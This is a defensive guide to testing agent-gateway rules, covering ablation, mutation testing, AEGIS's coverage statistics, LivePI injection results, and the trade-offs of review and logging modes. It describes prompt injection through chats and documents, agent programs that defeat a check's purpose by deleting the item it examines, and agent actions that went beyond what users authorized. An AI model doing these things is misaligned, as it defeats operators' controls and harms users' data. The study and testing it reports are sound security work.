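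In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) split their data before writing any rules. They used recorded failures from 282 coding tasks to write behavioral instructions for an agent, and held out another 100 tasks for testing. The instructions reduced the share of abnormal runs from 69.0 to 26.7 percent. Because the data were split by task, the same kind of problem, such as a missing file, could occur in both groups, so the result is better evidence about new tasks than about new kinds of failure.

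It also helps to have someone else write the held-out tests. *Bounded Loops* (2026) gave five agent programs the stated purpose of a check and a finished piece of work, but not the code that performed the check. The programs had to change the work so that it met the requirement literally but defeated its purpose. One recurring trick was to delete the item the check was supposed to examine. The invoice company could likewise have a colleague write tests from a description of the forbidden effect and the list of tools, without seeing the rules.

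Once the rule writer has seen which held-out tests failed and fixed the rules, those tests no longer measure how well the rules handle unseen techniques. The company should keep the tests, but it needs new techniques for the next measurement.

### Removing one rule at a time

The tester can check the test set with an ablation, as Liu did, by removing one rule, rerunning every test and seeing which ones fail. Removing the rule about internal files should make the salary-review test fail. If every test still passes, either another rule blocks the same attacks or no test depends on the missing rule. Liu's main test did not detect the removal of several checks that mattered, so before calling a rule redundant, the tester should try to write an attack that only that rule would stop.

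Mutation testing extends this idea from missing rules to other small faults. A program makes many copies of a policy, each with one deliberate fault, such as a permission turned into a prohibition or a condition that is always true. The tests detect a fault if at least one request gets a different answer under the faulty copy than under the original policy.

Martin and Xie's *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (2007) applied mutation testing to 11 policies. On average, 50 random requests per policy reached 89 percent of the rules but detected only 47 percent of the faults. Requests designed to reach each rule covered 99 percent of the rules but detected only 59 percent of the faults, so reaching a rule is not enough to show that it is correct.

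Their tests detected fewer than 11 percent of faults in how a policy resolves conflicts between rules, for example when "the first match decides" became "any permission wins". Some of these changes may not have affected any request, in which case no test could have detected them. But rule order matters for agents too, as the difference between Claude Code and Docker's agent shows. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) also adds new rules to a policy to see whether the tests check the default decision for requests that no existing rule covers.

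Ordinary tests often miss missing restrictions because they rarely attempt what a rule forbids. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), ordinary test suites detected only 41 to 58 percent of the faults that removed or relaxed a restriction. Detecting these faults reliably required tests that tried the forbidden action.

Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, found the same weakness in a program he had written to verify evidence files. He deleted its 112 statements that could reject a file, one at a time, and in 75 cases every test still passed. He then fixed four known defects and added tests for them, but the tests still detected only 39 of 119 deletions. Writing a test for each untested rejection raised this to 112. Some of that gain was inevitable, because he wrote the new tests for the statements he was deleting. Still, the result suggests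 that a company shouldn't write tests only for past incidents.

If two rules block the same attack, a test that checks only the outcome won't reveal that one of them has stopped working. Tests for web application firewalls, which filter requests to websites, can avoid this by naming the rule that should respond. In an example from *Go-FTW*, a program for running such tests, an attack must trigger a particular rule and a harmless request must not trigger it. An agent gateway could log which rule caused each refusal, so that a tester can check both the rule and the outcome.

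OWASP CRS (2017), a project that maintains free firewall rules, reported that repeatable attack tests had already exposed several underperforming rules. From version 3.0, the project required tests with all new rules and most changes to existing ones.

### Attackers who know the rules

A tester has to assume that attackers know the rules. Many rule sets are public, and a vendor may give every customer the same defaults. Even if a rule set is secret, an attacker who can see which calls fail can gradually work out what it blocks.

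Once a colleague who hasn't seen the rules has finished their tests, someone should read the rules and look for other ways to cause the forbidden effect. Zhu and colleagues recommend such tests because they found that permitted tools and commands could still lead to operations that a protection was meant to prevent. In the file-sharing case, a reader would soon notice that the rule covers only `share_file` and try every other tool that can change who may open a file. If several of them work, restricting outside access in the document store itself may be better than adding another rule for each tool.

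### When to test again

A test result applies only to the rules, tools and software that the tester used. Different changes call for different tests.

| Change | Tests to run |
|---|---|
| New tool | New attacks that could cause each forbidden effect through it, plus all existing scripted pairs |
| Changed schema or tool description | Scripted pairs for that tool, with new cases for any added field or changed default; live tests if the description changed |
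| New model | Live tests, and scripted tests of any rule that relies on the model |
| Edited rule | All scripted pairs, including the legitimate calls, and an ablation of the edited rule |
| New gateway software | All scripted pairs |

According to OWASP CRS's *Testing the Rule Set*, the project runs its test suite automatically as part of development, and some tests can fail on a different firewall engine because the engines aren't fully compatible. A company that moves its rules to another gateway may have the same problem.

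An overall pass rate can hide a new fault, because a fault can affect only the tests that reach it. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) tested whether suites could detect small changes to an agent's configuration, such as a deleted policy clause or a renamed argument. If three of 90 tests use `share_file` and a schema change breaks all three, the pass rate falls by just 3.3 percentage points, even though the tool's protection or its legitimate use no longer works. The tester should therefore compare each test's result with its previous one, starting with the tests that involve the changed part.

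## Scoring a rule set and choosing what to block

After the tests, the company has a list of calls that its rules stopped or allowed. It still has to work out how far to trust the totals and what the gateway should do when a rule matches. AEGIS, the gateway that mistook ordinary OR filters for SQL injection, is a good example because Yuan and colleagues published a count for every class of attack they tested.

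### How AEGIS checks a call

AEGIS patches the libraries through which an agent communicates with its model. When the model writes a tool call, the patched library pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway, which works in three stages:

1. It extracts all the text in the arguments, down to 32 levels of nested fields and up to 10,000 pieces of text. If it has to leave anything out, it treats the call as suspicious.
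2. It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories. The contents of the arguments take priority over the tool's name, so a harmless name doesn't exempt a tool from the SQL patterns.
3. It checks the call against the operator's policies, which are written as JSON Schemas, and makes a decision.

AEGIS blocks a call that violates a policy, holds a call whose risk level is high or critical, and allows the rest. The agent waits up to five minutes for a reviewer when a call is held. Yuan and colleagues don't state what happens when that time runs out, so an operator should check that the call doesn't run.

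AEGIS stopped all 48 attacks in the test. The last column of the table gives the lowest coverage consistent with each count if the attacks were a random sample.

| Class | Patterns | Attacks stopped | Lower bound on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 7 | 11 of 11 | 71.5% |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 11 of 11 | 71.5% |
| Shell injection | 4 | 8 of 8 | 63.1% |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 4 | 7 of 7 | 59.0% |
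| Sensitive files | 2 | 6 of 6 | 54.1% |
| Deeply nested arguments | None | 3 of 3 | 29.2% |
| Data sent out | 1 | 2 of 2 | 15.8% |
| Personal data | 1 | No attacks | Untested |
| Total | 22 | 48 of 48 | 92.6% |

The nested attack class has no patterns of its own because its three attacks test the extraction stage. No attack uses a poisoned or changed tool description, and none involves delegation.

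The prompt-injection result is also narrower than its name suggests. AEGIS scans what the agent sends to a tool, not what the tool returns. In one of the paper's examples, it blocks a web search because the query contains a known jailbreak phrase. This check doesn't protect the model from a malicious web page, and a search for such a phrase may be harmless.

### What 48 out of 48 supports

Suppose someone could draw SQL attacks at random from a large pool, and AEGIS would stop 71.5 percent of that pool. The chance of drawing 11 attacks and seeing it stop all of them would be 0.715 multiplied by itself 11 times, or 2.5 percent. If its true coverage were any lower, a perfect result would be even less likely. A two-sided 95 percent interval leaves out 2.5 percent at each end, so 71.5 percent is its lower bound. For *n* attacks and no misses, the formula is:

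```
lower bound = 0.025 ^ (1/n)
```

This is the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, method. The usual textbook formula, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, doesn't work here because the standard error is zero when there are no misses. It would put coverage at exactly 100 percent after only two attacks.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small test sets instead of the textbook formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). In simulations reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the Wilson interval contained the true rate about 95 percent of the time with 15 to 100 test items. A simple bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, did so 69 percent of the time with 15 items and 91 percent with 100.

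The exact method is more cautious than Wilson's when there are very few attacks. If a rule set blocks two out of two, Wilson's lower bound on the block rate is 34 percent and the exact one is 16 percent, both too low to give much assurance against data leaks.

The attacks weren't a random sample. Yuan and colleagues took them from techniques in OWASP's lists and earlier benchmarks, which a rule writer probably knows too, whereas real attackers choose whatever works. The 71.5 percent lower bound from 11 successes assumes random sampling, so the true coverage could be lower. Liu acknowledges this limitation, describing his scripted cases as "not independent samples from an attack population".

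The formula is most useful for planning. The table gives the number of attacks needed in one class if the rules miss none.

| Coverage to demonstrate | Attacks needed |
|---|---|
| At least 90% | 36 |
| At least 95% | 72 |
| At least 99% | 368 |

Demonstrating 95 percent coverage of one class takes 72 attacks with no misses, or 110 with one miss. The invoice company has rules for nine classes, so it would need 648 attacks with no misses to demonstrate this for all of them.

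Those attacks have to differ in technique, not just wording. Some rules don't need so many tests. If a grant permits mail to six named people, a tester can learn more by reading the code and trying each recipient field with a permitted and a forbidden address than by sending 72 differently worded emails. Large samples matter most for text patterns and model judges, because nobody can list all the inputs that might get past them.

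### False alarms when attacks are rare

AEGIS also stopped 6 of 500 legitimate calls, a false-positive rate of 1.2 percent. The Wilson interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6 percent, again assuming a random sample.

A 1.2 percent false-alarm rate produces many false alarms because nearly all of an agent's calls are harmless. Suppose the invoice company's agents make 100,000 calls in a month and ten of them are harmful. If the gateway catches all ten, it also stops about 1,200 of the other 99,990, so only one alarm in 121 is genuine. At a minute per alarm, a reviewer would spend about 20 hours to find ten harmful calls. With the false-alarm rate at the low or high end of its interval, there would be roughly 550 or 2,600 false alarms.

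This example already assumes perfect detection, so the company can only improve the result by reducing the false-positive rate, which usually causes some misses. Anthropic measured this trade-off for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a second model that reviews the agent's actions. The classifier's fast filter flags anything doubtful, and a slower step then reconsiders each flagged action.

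| Detector | Harmful calls missed, of 10 | False alarms in 100,000 calls | False alarms per harmful call caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS's false-positive rate, with perfect detection assumed | 0 | 1,200 | 120 |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 0.7 | 8,500 | 910 |
| Anthropic's filter and second step | 1.7 | 400 | 48 |

The second step cuts the false-positive rate from 8.5 to 0.4 percent but raises the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 to 17 percent. The false-positive rates come from 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees, while the miss rates come from only 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorized. With so few actions, the true miss rate after the second step could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent.

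Missing one dangerous action in six may be acceptable in exchange for so few interruptions if the coding agent would otherwise run without checks, but that miss rate would be too high for a rule that protects payroll.

### Why one average misleads

A high total can hide failures in a small class of attacks. AEGIS's total of 48 out of 48 gives a lower bound of 92.6 percent, much higher than for any single class, but 22 of the 48 attacks are SQL or prompt injection and only two send data out. If AEGIS had missed those two, its total would still have been 96 percent.

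The overall false-positive rate of 1.2 percent also understates the rate for SQL queries, because all six wrongly stopped calls were queries. If 100 of the 500 calls were queries, for example, the rate for queries would be 6 percent. An agent that mostly queries invoices would therefore have far more calls wrongly stopped than one that mostly reads files.

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested prompt injection on an OpenClaw agent by planting instructions in seven places. The agent ran on a real virtual machine, with test accounts for email and chat and a small cryptocurrency wallet. The table gives the results for GPT-5.3-Codex without added defenses, with the three chat services combined.

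| Where the instruction arrived | Attacks that succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Email | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| Local documents | 17 of 50 | 34% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Public tutorial posts | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| Total | 46 of 169 | 27% |

Weighting each row equally would raise the average from 27 to 51 percent. Neither number would help an operator decide what to fix, but the group-chat results could. Those attacks succeeded against all five models in the study, apparently because OpenClaw passed group members' messages to the model in the same form as the user's own requests.

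No choice of weights solves this, because the right weights depend on how often each attack occurs and how much damage it does at a particular company.

### A score sheet

A score sheet should keep these results apart. This one uses AEGIS's published figures.

| Entry | AEGIS |
|---|---|
| Attacks stopped, by class | All, in seven classes of 2 to 11 attacks |
| Classes without a test | Personal data, tool descriptions, delegation |
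| Legitimate calls wrongly stopped | 6 of 500, all SQL queries |
| Legitimate tasks completed | Not reported |
| Calls held for a person | Not reported separately |
| Delay | Median 8.3 ms; 99th percentile 23.1 ms |

The sheet should mark an untested class as "untested" rather than zero or "covered". For example, AEGIS has a pattern for personal data, so that class would count toward mapped coverage even though no attack has tested it.

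Results by class should come from tests run before any repairs, because those results are a better guide to how the rules will handle new attacks. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) reports results from before and after repairs for a set of security checks on coding agents. The checks blocked 124 of 132 attacks at first, and all 132 after the researchers added rules for some of the misses.

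In the same study, a small language model acting as judge blocked every attack but also refused 118 of 120 legitimate calls.

Results should list completed tasks separately because an agent might recover from a wrongly blocked call with one retry, or it might abandon an hour's work over one file it couldn't read.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban measured disruption by counting interrupted tool calls. With a text filter and rules on tool calls in place, GPT-5.3-Codex worked through 123 ordinary tasks and made 899 calls. The defense held 8 of these calls and blocked 1, a total of 1.0 percent. If those nine calls came from nine different tasks, it interrupted about 7 percent of the tasks. The study doesn't report how many tasks the agent completed with and without the defense, so the low interruption rate is only indirect evidence that the work didn't suffer.

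None of the attacks succeeded against the same defense, but the researchers had written seven of the rules for the resources those attacks target. They also warn that their custom rules didn't cover many tools used in the ordinary tasks. A company that protects more of its tools would probably interrupt more calls.

AEGIS's results don't separate held calls from blocked ones. The design sends high-risk calls to a person, yet the paper describes all 48 attacks as blocked. In one example, the caption describes an email containing personal data as allowed, but the gateway's recorded decision is to hold it.

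AEGIS's delay figures come from 1,000 calls on a local installation, and a gateway elsewhere on the network would take longer. The paper's text and chart disagree slightly (the chart gives a median of 8.1 ms), but the difference hardly matters when a model takes at least a second to respond. A call held for review can wait much longer, because the reviewer may be unavailable and AEGIS checks for a decision every two seconds.

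### What reviewers approve

When a rule is uncertain, the value of holding a call for review depends on the reviewer. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission prompts, and warned of approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer approval figure of 97 percent. Chen and Lin conclude that a list of commands for a person to review largely becomes an allowlist.

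A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 percent of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 percent of them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

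A controlled study in the same post is more convincing. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. They refused about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

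This is a company's study of its own product, and the testers had less at stake than real developers because the code wasn't theirs. A dedicated security reviewer would presumably do better than they did. The result is still bad enough that a company should change how it counts held calls.

If the gateway holds all ten harmful calls in the earlier example of a month with 100,000 calls, along with 1,200 harmless ones, a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of harmful calls stops one or two of the ten. At the 5 percent rate, the reviewer stops about one every two months. Nearly all the harm still occurs because the reviewer approves most of the harmful calls that the rules held.

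Too many permission prompts also lead people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

### Blocking, holding or logging

When a rule matches, the company has to consider how much damage the call could do, whether anyone could undo it, and how often the rule is right (its precision). A sensible policy for the invoice company might look like this:

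| What the rule detects | Worst effect | Can the company undo it? | Precision | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of the whole invoice table | Loss of every invoice | Only from a backup | High | Block |
| An internal file shared with an outside account | Salaries become known | No | High | Block |
| Customer data in an email to an address not on file | A stranger receives it | No | Medium | Hold |
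| Four invoices marked as duplicates | Reports omit them | Yes, until the cleanup job runs | Medium | Log and check daily |
| An OR condition in a query | None by itself | Nothing to undo | Very low | Log, or drop the pattern |

Severity alone would be a poor guide to what to block. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a command is held because it deletes a running copy of a program on a server cluster. That looks destructive, but cluster software usually replaces such a copy automatically. By contrast, an email can't be taken back once it is sent, even though sending one is routine.

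Some changes do little direct damage but weaken other controls. The rules for Anthropic's classifier therefore cover disabling logs and changing the agent's own permissions, alongside irreversible deletion and sending data outside. A company can't recover the records it missed while logging was off, even though logging is easy to turn back on.

Blocking a call can disturb people less than holding it, since the agent gets an immediate refusal and can look for another way to do the task. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent usually has to retry once after a false alarm. Claude Code asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and if no user is present, it ends the run. Blocking works if the agent has a permitted alternative. If the agent can't finish the task without the wrongly blocked call, someone has to correct the rule.

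The company may want no approval option for a few actions. Auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which is harder to do absentmindedly than clicking a button.

The remaining option, holding a call for human review, suits calls that are serious, hard to undo and too varied for a precise rule. The gateway should hold few enough that a person can read each one. At the rate in Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban's test, it would hold about 890 of 100,000 calls, or roughly 40 every working day, which is probably too many for someone with another job. The company could reduce the number by adding known customer addresses to the grant, so that only unfamiliar addresses need review.

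For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. Its study doesn't contradict this advice, because reviewing one database migration a week is very different from being a tester who is answering the fiftieth prompt of a session.

Narrowing an imprecise rule can also weaken it. Yuan and colleagues suggest fixing their six false alarms with a tool-specific exception. If that exception turns off the OR pattern for the database tool, it removes the check where SQL attacks are most likely to arrive.

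### A trial in logging mode

Test sets contain the legitimate calls somebody thought of, and real traffic will include others. The company should therefore run a new rule in logging mode first, so the gateway records what the rule would have done without enforcing it.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how an operator of Amazon's agent gateway, Bedrock AgentCore, can set a single policy to log only while the others continue to block requests. For each new policy, the gateway counts the requests the policy matched and, separately, the requests whose outcome it would have changed. The second count is more useful, because a new policy may match many requests that an existing policy already blocks.

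The operator can also put the whole policy set in logging mode, where it blocks no calls. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* recommends testing in this mode before enforcement to avoid unintended denials. This suits a gateway that has never enforced any rules, but on one already protecting live data, it would switch off every existing rule just to test one.

For the invoice company, a trial could go like this:

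1. Run the scripted attacks and their legitimate partners in a test environment, and fix any failures.
2. Set the new rule to log only. Keep the existing rules and the database permissions in force, since a harmful call that only the new rule detects will run.
3. Collect traffic for long enough to include unusual work. AWS suggests days or weeks. The invoice company should include a month's end, when the nightly job reads every customer's record to prepare statements.
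4. Have someone who knows the work label the calls that the rule would have stopped, or a random sample if there are too many.
5. Narrow the rule if it would have stopped legitimate calls, then rerun the scripted tests.
6. Switch the rule to blocking or holding, and return it to logging if it causes trouble.

If the rule would have stopped none of about 3,700 legitimate calls, the exact method puts its false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, assuming that the calls are independent and later traffic is similar. Agents often repeat nearly the same call, so the calls are not fully independent, and the company should use several times that many.

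Measuring coverage still requires the test attacks, because a trial with no changed decisions isn't evidence that the rule stops attacks. AWS describes a sustained count of zero changed decisions as a sign that the policy won't block current traffic, but a rule that never matches anything would produce the same count. Checking a sample of the calls that the rule allowed won't help much either. If ten of 100,000 allowed calls were harmful, a random sample of 500 would most likely include none of them.

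Logging mode also can't show how an agent responds to a refusal. The logged call runs, so the agent never has to look for an alternative, and its later actions all depend on the call having succeeded. The company could first enforce the rule for one team and compare how many tasks that team's agents finish before and after.

New policies can also interact with each other, which a trial can miss because AWS evaluates each logged policy against the active policies but not against other logged ones. Suppose the company drafts a permission for refunds and a ban on refunds over $200, while no active policy permits refunds. The ban would change no decisions in the trial because the gateway already refuses every refund, but it could start blocking calls once the permission is active. The company should therefore activate the ban before the permission, so that no large refund gets through, and then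 watch how many refunds the ban stops.
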